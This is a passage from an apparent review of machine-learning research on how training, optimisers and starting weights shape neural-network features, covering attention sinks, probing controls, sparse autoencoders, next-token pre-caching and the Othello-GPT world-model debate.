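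They also tested the theory on Meta's LLaMA-2 and report that the results confirmed some of their predictions. This suggests that the simple model describes real ones in some respects. The test can't show how much of the structure comes from the optimiser, because that would require retraining the same model with a different optimiser. The proof also relies on the maximum-margin direction being unique. It always is for gradient descent, but for Adam several directions can have the same maximum margin.

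Jiang and colleagues call linearity "a by-product" of how a model learns conditional probabilities, but it doesn't fit neatly into any one of the four classes. Information about gender is instrumentally selected, since it helps to predict pronouns and much else. It is arranged along a line partly because the model gets the probabilities right and partly because of the route gradient descent takes towards probabilities of zero. The optimiser's bias acts only on a problem that the objective has set, so there is no clear answer to whether training selected *linearity*.

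### When the optimiser decides whether a useful feature appears

Vasudeva and colleagues found a more striking joint effect. They generated two classes of points, one forming a single cluster on the left and the other forming two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The horizontal coordinate alone is enough to classify most points correctly, but the best classifier also uses the vertical coordinate, which gives it a bent boundary.

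The next experiment used networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. Gradient descent lined up every unit with the horizontal axis and produced a straight decision boundary, while Adam spread the units over three directions and produced a bent one. The vertical part of the gradient was never zero, but the horizontal part outweighed it in gradient descent. The simplest version of Adam keeps only the sign of each part of the gradient, so it changes the vertical weights as fast as the horizontal ones.

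The proofs cover that simplest version, with a linear loss, unlimited data and a fixed output layer. Vasudeva and colleagues also compared the optimisers on six benchmark datasets with misleading shortcuts, including collections of photographs and online comments, and Adam did better on these too.

Of the two solutions in this case, the bent boundary makes fewer errors under fairly general conditions. Using the vertical coordinate therefore helps, but only one of the optimisers produces a network that uses it. Explaining a model's feature by saying that it lowers the loss is therefore incomplete, because the optimiser also has to be able to find the feature.

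### What survives from the starting weights

In the two-point example, gradient descent only moves w along (2, 1). The component of w in the perpendicular direction, (1, −2), has no effect on either training point, so gradient descent leaves it at its starting value. The example doesn't show whether anything similar happens in a transformer.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random tokens to untrained transformers. If a network predicted every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 equally often, it would predict each one about 0.002% of the time. One untrained GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for 10.2% of the sequences. The same architecture with a different random seed predicted another token 6.35% of the time. The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-2-style network, where the most common prediction occurred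 less than 0.1% of the time.

The MLP blocks, which process each token separately, are the main cause. Their activation functions treat positive and negative numbers differently. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its outputs can't cancel and all have a component in the same direction. The average cosine similarity between two unrelated inputs starts at zero, rises to 1/π (about 0.32) after one random ReLU layer and 0.49 after two, and approaches 1 with more layers. With tanh, which is symmetric, it stays at zero.

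Attention amplifies the effect because, in an untrained network, it roughly averages the tokens so far, which cancels their differences and keeps what they have in common. In a simplified model, averaging 128 tokens raises the similarity from 0.32 to 0.98. The network's most frequent prediction is usually the token whose vector lines up best with the shared direction, and the random seed determines which token that is.

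To see whether the bias survives training, Li and colleagues trained the network with seed 42 on a large collection of web pages. They picked the 50 dimensions of the last hidden layer with the highest average activation before training, and correlated each dimension's values on 10,000 random sequences before training with its values at later checkpoints. For comparison, they did the same with a network that had started from seed 123. The correlations with the network's own starting point were small and overlapped with those from the comparison, but they were consistently higher. Li and colleagues call the surviving pattern "weak but non-negligible". The test measured only hidden activations on random input, so it doesn't show that the trained network still favours the same tokens, or that the bias affects its predictions on ordinary text.

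Even a weak trace of the starting weights can identify a network, given enough measurements. The fingerprinting method SeedPrint finds the dimensions with high average activations in both models being compared. It then correlates each dimension's activations between the two models across random inputs, and tests whether the correlations exceed those between unrelated random numbers. Li and colleagues trained networks from four seeds on the same data in the same order. SeedPrint matched each network to its own starting weights, with p-values below 0.003, and found no match in the four mismatched pairs they tested. It also linked LLaMA-2-7B to CodeLlama-7B, which had trained on a further 500 billion tokens. This is weaker evidence about starting weights, because CodeLlama started from LLaMA-2's trained weights, so the match could reflect what LLaMA-2 had learned.

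This trace of the random seed is the clearest example of an inherited property in a language model. Ordinary training does not depend on the trace or completely remove it. Starting weights can also matter in practice, for instance when a model trained on another model's outputs picks up that model's traits.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

At each position, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. In trained language models, many heads put a large share of that weight on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. The first tokens also develop massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest. The training loss has no term for attention sinks or massive activations.

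A common explanation is that a head with nothing to contribute must still put its attention somewhere, and the first token is a harmless place. On this account, massive activations act as a numerical bias that absorbs the surplus attention. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that models become unstable on long texts if the software discards the first tokens to save memory. This suggests that finished models depend on sinks, but that dependence doesn't explain how the sinks arose.

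Li and colleagues trace them to the architecture. If untrained attention is a running average, the output at position i averages i roughly independent vectors, so its variance is about 1/i of the original. The first position keeps its full variance, while the hundredth has a hundredth of it. They suggest that this makes the first token stand out before training, and that the model then learns to use it as a stable reference point.

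To test this, they trained small LLaMA-style networks from scratch with a correction that evens out the variance. One version multiplied each head's output at position i by √i, and the other by √(i/T), where T is the maximum length. They counted a head as a sink if the first token received more than a quarter of its attention on average, and they measured prediction quality with perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token; lower is better).

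| Network | Sinks after training | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Common | 21.33 | 30.36 |
| Multiplied by √i | Fewer | 21.95 | 28.70 |
| Multiplied by √(i/T) | Almost none | 21.02 | 30.48 |

A small network can therefore predict text about equally well without sinks. Li and colleagues describe sinks in one place as a statistical by-product "rather than a learned strategy" and in another as "learned artifacts". "Learned" is the better word because sinks form during training. Uniform attention over 32 tokens would give the first token an average weight of only 0.13, and less in longer sequences, so an untrained head falls well short of the threshold. The architecture may still determine that the sink falls on the first token.

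It is less clear whether sinks are useful. The correction stayed in place throughout training, so it may have removed the need for sinks along with whatever triggers them. A head in a standard transformer may still benefit from a place to put attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Training most plausibly selected sinks instrumentally, because they solve a problem the architecture creates, but the results would also fit if sinks were a by-product of the uneven variance. The classification of massive activations is even less certain, because the experiment measured attention and perplexity, not the size of the activations.

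### The same picture from two kinds of search

All these networks were trained on a fixed objective. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares such training with how networks evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. Users chose the pictures they liked from 15 at a time, and the software mutated and recombined the corresponding networks to make the next 15. It also added neurons and connections over time. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

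Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network from Picbreeder into an ordinary layered network that computes the same function. They gave that architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull image. The two networks' pictures look identical. The shared architecture made the Picbreeder solution available, but gradient descent found a different one.

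Each neuron's activation over all the pixels can be displayed as an image, which makes the difference easy to see. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden layers hold a patchwork of irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do the same job in different places, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs unrelated things.

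Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that correspond to no particular feature. They found the same difference for a butterfly and an apple, and in networks with only ReLU activations. A linear change of coordinates can hide structure, so they also looked along principal components and moved the weights in random directions, and still found the disorder.

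They attribute the difference mainly to the order of discovery, because symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a face. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. Picbreeder's users chose among mutated copies, so a lineage continued only if random changes to its weights produced pictures that people liked. Picbreeder therefore selected in every generation for orderly responses to weight changes, which are what the weight-changing experiment measured, whereas gradient descent on the pixel error never tested for them. The orderly structure in the Picbreeder network is plausibly instrumentally selected. The disorder in the trained network is unselected, though the study doesn't show how much of it came from the updates and how much remained from the random starting weights.

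The skull network is weak evidence about language models. Each network learned one picture, with every pixel in the training set, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that transformers differ in important ways and that more varied data might unify the fragments. Their examples from language models are mostly errors. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Inconsistent answers can have many causes besides a fractured interior. Consistent answers don't rule one out either, because the skull network is fractured inside yet makes no visible errors, which was the point of the comparison.

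Later work shows that gradient descent is less limited than the skull example suggests. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of the Picbreeder networks, randomised the other weights and retrained them with Adam. Many resulting features were symmetric, though the structure was fragile. They also started from dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, cutting one network from 5,477 weights to 343. More of the structure then appeared, but only at certain depths, and standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights produced none of it. So the architecture accounts for some of what Kumar and colleagues attributed to the search.

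Two of the original researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, have since helped to develop a remedy that still uses gradient descent. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and penalise the first network when its activations are hard to reconstruct. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular hidden layers. They also tried the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, a task on which networks typically fit the training problems early and solve new ones only much later. Combined with weight decay, the penalty reduced the median number of steps the transformer needed to solve new problems by a factor of about 12. Regular structure may therefore help a network generalise even when it does not change the training loss.

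Once the penalty is part of the loss, compressibility becomes a targeted property, and the butterfly's internal symmetry becomes instrumentally selected because it makes the activations easier to compress.

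## Experiments in which networks store information their task cannot use

In an ordinary trained network, it is hard to tell which internal structure helps with the task. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a dataset in which a chosen property cannot help with the task, training a network on it, and then probing the network for that property.

### Sentences that all share a tense

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind, which tested whether networks rely on the properties that probes find in them. The experiment used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers had been probing inference networks for grammatical properties such as tense, and often took a successful probe as a sign that the network relied on the property.

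They started with MultiNLI, a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs, and extracted three control datasets. One contained only sentences with a past-tense main verb, one only sentences with a singular subject, and one only sentences with a singular object. A property that never varies can't help a network distinguish entailment from contradiction. For comparison, they trained identical networks on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI data, in which the property varied. They then froze the networks and trained probes on sentences with both values of the property.

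These are the results for a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes each sentence forwards and backwards and here averages its states into one vector:

| Training condition | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained word vectors, property varies | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Pretrained word vectors, property constant | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Random word vectors, property varies | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
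| Random word vectors, property constant | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Making the property useless for the task barely changed the probe's accuracy, but the choice of word vectors changed it a lot. The pretrained vectors came from earlier training on a different task and already contained a lot of grammatical information. In networks trained on all of MultiNLI, replacing them with random vectors cut the tense probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. Much of the tense information therefore came from the pretrained vectors, and training on inference didn't remove it.

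Ravichander and colleagues labelled tense automatically, and their labels agreed with those of the probing benchmark only 89% of the time, so the control datasets probably included some present-tense sentences. A constant property is also easy to preserve, like the unobserved directions in Braun and colleagues' analysis, which never vary in the training data. Although the design makes tense useless for the task, the network could still let tense affect its answers, because this would cause no errors on the training data.

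### A letter placed at random

Ravichander and colleagues also ran a stricter test with a property that varied. Their "sentences" were strings of up to 30 a's and b's, and one string followed from another if both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c after the first character in a random half of the strings. The c was in the network's input, but its presence gave no information about the answer.

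An LSTM with 200 hidden units got every held-out pair right, yet a probe could tell whether a string contained a randomly included letter c 90.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for guessing. Because the network made no mistakes, the c never changed an answer, so the network encoded this information without using it for its task. When c appeared only in pairs where the correct answer was yes, the probe reached 100%. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether information is useful for the task, since accuracy for the random c was within ten points of accuracy for a c that indicated the answer.

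They then tried to remove the c by training a second classifier to detect it and penalising the network whenever that classifier succeeded. The classifier's accuracy dropped to chance or below, but new probes trained afterwards still detected the c at least 94.5% of the time, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty changed how the network encoded the letter without erasing it. Reducing the number of hidden units worked better, since smaller networks solved the task equally well and retained less information about the c.

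None of this shows that training caused the network to store the c. A recurrent network mixes every letter into its running state, so even one with random weights could retain some information about the c.

### What untrained networks already contain

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, measured how much information random weights can preserve. They fed pretrained word vectors into an LSTM with random weights and compared it with InferSent, a similar network trained on natural language inference. Probes predicted tense with 86.6% accuracy from the random network's sentence representations and 86.8% from InferSent's. Accuracy was 84.0% and 84.8% for subject number, and 79.5% and 80.5% for object number.

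Ravichander and colleagues studied these same three properties, which helps to explain their result. Training on inference added at most one point to what a random network passes on from the word vectors, so it hardly mattered whether the training data made the property useful. Training made more difference to tasks that depend on word order. The best random network detected swaps of adjacent words 62.9% of the time, while SkipThought, a network trained to predict neighbouring sentences, detected them 69.4% of the time.

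Random networks also preserve the identity of individual words, which can make probe results misleading. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may succeed by identifying the word, even if the network does not represent the category.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used images of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, to name either the large letter or the small one, which made the other letter irrelevant to the task. Before training, a linear probe on the network's last convolutional layer could identify each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing among the 23 possible letters. Training made the relevant letter easier to identify and the irrelevant one harder, but the probe still identified the irrelevant letter more often than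 chance, so training had only partly removed information the network had at the start.

Training could also make a useful property harder to read. In a second set of images, colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. After training, a probe could read colour almost perfectly, but in some layers shape was harder to read than it had been in the untrained network. The network favoured the property that was easier to read before training.

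The same problem affects a newer method that researchers use on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where the directions dⱼ come from a large learned dictionary and almost all the coefficients zⱼ are zero for any given input. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature. To score one, they have a language model write an explanation of when it is active, then test whether the explanation picks out the right examples.

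Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, especially at the larger sizes, interpretability scores were about as high for the random models as for the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred. A likely reason for the random models' high scores is that each word still gives the network a consistent input, so a direction can respond to one rare word, and "active on this word" is an easy explanation to verify.

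The features did differ. In the random models, most responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score fails to show what more autoencoders find in trained models, not that they find nothing more. They also cite work on chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

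Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept its directions close to random ones. These versions scored close to normal autoencoders for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), when used as probes (0.69 against 0.72) and at changing a model's output in a targeted way (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four standard autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features while reproducing 71% of the variance in the data.

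A claim that training produced a feature therefore requires comparing the trained network with an untrained one. Even if probes are equally accurate on both, training may have made the information easier to extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this as the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to learn the probe. By this measure, trained and random networks differ greatly even where their probe accuracies are close. Training may also preserve an inherited feature because it helps, in which case the feature is instrumentally selected even though it was there from the start.

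### Features that matter equally but differ in strength

Other experiments make two features equally useful and measure how strongly the network represents each one. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Of its two outputs, the easy one copied a single input, and the hard one indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The inputs were independent, and the network learned to produce both outputs perfectly on new lists.

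To measure a feature's strength, they predicted the activations h in the last hidden layer from the feature's value f, using linear regression. With h centred on zero, the share of the variance that f explains is

R² = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(f)‖² / E‖h‖²

where ĥ(f) is the regression's prediction. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give the size of the gap: the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. For a feature that is on half the time, the explained variance grows with the square of the distance between the average "on" and "off" activations. A tenfold gap in variance therefore means that the easy feature moves the activations about three times as far. The output layer can compensate with larger weights for the hard feature, which is why the loss tolerates the imbalance.

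Several causes contribute to the gap:

- **Learning order.** The network learns the easy feature almost at once. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.
- **Complexity.** A network can compute the hard feature through different intermediate steps, which spread its variance over several patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted all the patterns its four inputs could form, the gap disappeared.
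- **Prevalence.** Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

Transformers also tended to represent features more strongly if they had to report them earlier in their output. The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. With moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), networks trained with the Adam optimiser slightly favoured the hard feature. In one experiment, residual networks, a type of image classifier, represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first.

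The easy feature also kept growing long after the network had learned it, and it grew fastest while the network was improving at the hard one. Some of this growth could be a by-product of updates that helped the network learn the hard feature. The growth could also have lowered the loss directly, since a classifier's loss usually keeps falling as it gives its correct answers higher probability.

The loss targets both features because it measures both answers, but it doesn't measure how strongly the network represents one feature relative to the other. This matters for interpretability because many methods look for the directions with the most variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two strongest directions of variation in the activations, the network still got every easy answer right but did no better than chance on the hard ones. A researcher who looked only at those two directions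 would miss that the network also computes the hard answer.

### From encoded to used

A sceptic can accept all these results but object that a probe shows only what an outside observer can extract, not what the network uses. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that activations can contain "leftover" information that later computation never accesses. This is a good objection to any claim that a model relies on a feature because a probe can read it, but a much weaker one to the claim that networks contain unselected information, since unused information is a natural candidate for being unselected.

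To test whether the network used each feature, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between its typical activations with and without the feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This flipped the network's answer about that feature on every example, and didn't affect its answer about the other feature unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as expected from its lower variance. So the network used both features, even though the hard one explained only about 5% of the variance.

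The same test would give the right answer for network C in the earlier example, where setting one hidden unit to zero made a useless input look important. An intervention is more informative when it matches a change that the network's inputs produce.

Another test is activation patching, described earlier as interchange interventions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied it to a vision transformer that counts shapes. In the final layers, a probe on an image patch containing a shape could read the total count more than 90% of the time, but replacing that patch's activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, yet copying a patch's activations from an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one changed the answer from one to two.

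The null result was inevitable at the last layer, because the classifier uses only a separate summary token. The count in the other tokens is probably a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so computations that help the summary token also run on tokens whose results go unused.

Two studies from 2026 show that the outcome can depend on where and when researchers test a network. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* tested models that identify emotions in speech, in ten combinations of model and dataset. Swapping the part of the activations that the output layer reads changed the answer 2 to 36 percentage points more often than a random swap did. Swapping emotional information outside that part had an effect of at most about 2 points. But when the study repeated the test at eight depths in one combination,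 the outside information had its greatest effect in the middle of the model, which a test at the final layer alone would have missed.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed the language model Pythia-6.9B through pretraining. By step 512, a probe could detect almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose the matching verb form no more often than chance. The output layer was reading along a different direction from the one that encoded subject number. If no other part of the model was using this information yet, it was unselected at first and became instrumentally selected once it helped to predict verbs.

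Probes can also appear to find information that a model does not encode, or miss information that it does. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 72 combinations of model and task. In all six models, a nonlinear probe had the correct colour of an object among its top ten predictions 82–88% of the time. But it did at least as well on control labels, which test whether a probe can fit arbitrary labels, so its success was not evidence that the models encoded colour. In ten of the 72 combinations, adding a vector to the activations could steer the model towards the task, but the standard method of reading activations through the output layer found nothing. The nonlinear probe could read the information in five of these, but no method in the study could read it in the other five, three of which were colour tasks.

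Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of a system using information that an observer cannot read. It computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, so every intermediate result is useful to the computation but unreadable without the key. They also warn that causal tests can be incomplete. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on by first running a probe or a similar analysis, so they may never test a weakly represented feature. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of others.

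An imbalance that the original loss did not measure can affect later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of their small networks, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

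## How next-token prediction produces features useless for the next token

A language model makes a prediction at every position in a text, and later positions can use the activations of earlier ones through attention. Training can therefore build a feature at one position that helps predict later tokens, even if it doesn't help predict the next one.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced features that are useless for the next token to the parts of the training signal that produced them. They call a feature useless in this sense if some optimal predictor of the next token doesn't use it. In Othello, for example, the colour of a disc in a crowded corner may have no effect on which moves are legal now. But it may matter three moves later, and the training loss covers those moves too. So a feature can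 be useless for the next token and still be instrumentally selected.

### Three parts of the gradient

Let a be the activations at position i in some layer, and let Lⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j. The training loss adds up Lⱼ over all positions. To split its gradient, Rofin and colleagues use a stop-gradient. This operation doesn't change any number that the network computes, but when the software works backwards from the loss to the weights, it treats a as a constant. Any effect that a weight has on the loss by way of a then drops out of the gradient. If Lⱼ* is the loss with the gradient stopped at a, the three parts are

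direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*

pre-cached = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*), summed over later positions j > i

shared = Σ ∇Lⱼ*, summed over all positions

Each subtraction leaves only the part of the gradient that passed through a. Direct learning changes a because this improves the prediction at the same position. Pre-caching, a term from Wu, Morris and Levine's *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), changes a because later positions attend to it. Circuit sharing is the remainder, which doesn't pass through a at all. It can still change a because all positions share their weights, so an update that helps at position 20 also alters the activations at position 5. Adding the three parts cancels the starred terms and leaves the full gradient. (Positions before i can't see a, so they contribute only to the shared part.)

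A network with a single weight w is enough to show all this. The weight computes a feature at two positions, a₁ = wx₁ and a₂ = wx₂. The first prediction does not use a₁. The second prediction is a₁ + a₂, which misses its target by e, and its loss is e²/2. The gradient of this loss for w is e(x₁ + x₂), and blocking the gradient through a₁ leaves ex₂. For the feature at the first position, the direct part is therefore zero because the first prediction does not depend on it, the pre-cached part is ex₁, and the shared part is ex₂. If the second prediction used only a₂, the pre-cached part would also be zero, but training would still change a₁ because both features depend on w.

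Training selects a pre-cached feature instrumentally, because the feature lowers the loss on later tokens. A feature that is present at a position only because of circuit sharing is a by-product there, even if training selected it at other positions. The shape count that Huang and Chang could read from unused tokens in a vision transformer was probably such a by-product.

### Removing the indirect routes

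Wu and colleagues had already found a way to remove pre-caching with a method they call myopic training. Later positions can still read activations from earlier positions, but the gradients of their losses don't flow back through those activations. Training therefore shapes the computation at each position only to improve that position's own prediction.

One experiment tested this on a task where computing features in advance helps with later predictions. The inputs are random numbers. With probability p, the target is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten inputs; otherwise, it is the current input. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when needed. With p at 0.01, a normally trained two-layer transformer reached a scaled loss of 0.096, while a myopic one reached 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering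 zero. At this setting, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that no later target uses a given sine. The normally trained model still learned to compute the sines because doing so lowered the average loss. An instrumentally selected feature may therefore go unused in most of the texts where it appears.

Rofin and colleagues also wanted to remove circuit sharing, so they gave the model one set of weights for the early positions and a separate set for the later ones. In their simplest task, Majority, each example starts with ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of three. The next ten repeat whichever token was most frequent in the first ten, or are drawn from the tied tokens if there was a tie. The most frequent token so far doesn't help predict any of the first ten tokens. It becomes useful only at the tenth token, when the model predicts the eleventh.

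One experiment compared four versions of a two-layer transformer: normal, without pre-caching, without circuit sharing, and without either. During the random part of the sequence, linear probes were least accurate at reading the running majority from the models without either mechanism. Restoring either one made the majority easier to read. All four versions predicted the first token of the second half with 96% to 100% accuracy, so the task doesn't require a good record of the majority before the tenth token. Some of what the probes could still read in the models without either mechanism may have been present before training, since the running average in untrained attention already reflects how often each token has occurred.

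A harder version, Conditioned Majority, requires a feature that only pre-caching can build. The second half consists of whichever token most often came right after an A in the first half. In the natural solution, one layer marks each token that follows an A, and the next layer counts the marked tokens. Marking a token never helps predict the random token after it. Models with pre-caching reached 99% to 100% accuracy, and models without it reached 76%.

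### Measuring each part's contribution

Removing a route changes the whole training run, so Rofin and colleagues also developed a way to measure the three parts during ordinary training. They train a model, fit linear probes to it, and then repeat the run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Let v be a probe's direction, a the activations during the second run, and a′ the finished model's activations on the same input. The feature's distance from its final value is

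R = ½(v·a − v·a′)²

The influence of one part of the gradient is the rate at which R falls when the weights are updated using only that part. If its total influence over the whole run is positive, the part helped to build the feature, and if negative, it hindered it. With Adam, each part has its own running average so that the three contributions still add up to the actual step.

In the Majority task, the running majority came mostly from circuit sharing during the random part, so it was largely a by-product at those early positions. From the tenth token on, it came mostly from direct learning. In Conditioned Majority, pre-caching built the marking feature in models with separate weights for the two halves. Normal models showed no clear pattern, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that these models found a shortcut instead of the two-step solution.

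The method assumes that a feature lies along one fixed direction, so it would miss anything the model encodes in a less regular way. It also splits the gradient by position rather than by feature, and the pre-cached part passes through all the activations at a position, so that part can produce by-products too. A positive pre-cached influence is good evidence that later losses helped build a feature, but only an intervention could show that the feature itself was useful.

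### The dispute over Othello-GPT

In Othello, players take turns to place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can alter many squares, so a list of moves doesn't show the board directly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller collection of championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second. To rule out memorisation, they trained another model without games that began with one particular move. It still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

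A nonlinear probe could read the state of each square in the version trained on random games with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc. The model's predictions changed to fit the edited board. They had an average of 2.68 errors against that board's legal moves without the edit, and 0.12 with it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

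Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, that linear probes had done badly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, whereas the model records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. Relabelling the discs this way raised the probes' accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%, and adding a single vector was enough to edit a disc. However, from around the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the complete board. This suggests that it didn't always need the whole board, although edits to the board still changed its predictions late in the game.

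In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) questioned how coherent this record of the board is. They point out that predicting legal moves can be weak evidence of tracking a board. In their example, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full. They therefore tested whether a model allows the same longer continuations after openings that lead to the same board, and different ones after openings that lead to different boards.

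The championship version of Othello-GPT did poorly on both counts, and it failed immediately when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The random-game version did well on both and completed near-perfect games despite the replacements. Rofin and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that Othello-GPT's world model is fragile, but that is true only of the championship version.

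The following year, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found a subtler weakness in models trained on 20 million games. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled examples, and observed how it labelled other positions. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that organises games by their boards should treat any two different boards as unrelated. The transformer instead tended to give two boards the same label if they allowed the same next moves. On a scale where 1 means a model fully distinguishes different boards, it scored 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. They also fine-tuned a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions often had some squares wrong but still gave the correct set of legal moves.

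The transformer had still learned a lot about the board. After being fine-tuned to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network trained from scratch. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. Their conclusion is consistent with Vafa and colleagues' findings, because a model can encode the whole board but rely mostly on the legal moves when it learns a new task.

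The gradient split offers an explanation. Rofin and colleagues trained a smaller Othello model on random games and counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal next moves. Linear probes read useful squares better than useless ones in every layer, and the gap grew with depth. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part:

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
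|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but the influences from pre-caching and circuit sharing are positive. This would explain why probes can find the whole board, and why the model represents squares less reliably when they don't affect the next move. Circuit sharing seems to contribute the most to useless squares, though its interval slightly overlaps with the one for pre-caching. If it does contribute the most, the record of a useless square is mainly a by-product at that point in the game, and training selected a smaller part of the record because that part helps with later moves.

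The intervals come from a single training run of a six-layer model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between runs. They also cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. The test for usefulness is slightly too strict. When a move is legal because it traps discs along two lines, flipping a disc in either line leaves the move legal, even though the model needs information about at least one of the lines. Since Rofin and colleagues used only random games, their results are relevant to the 2025 finding, but not to the failure of the championship version.

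The original Othello-GPT also has a property that its training could not have selected. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured how much the activations of the version trained on random games change from one turn to the next, and found that the pattern is different around an illegal move. A detector based on this difference ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The training games contained no illegal moves, so reacting to one could never have lowered the loss.

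### Stories and computer code

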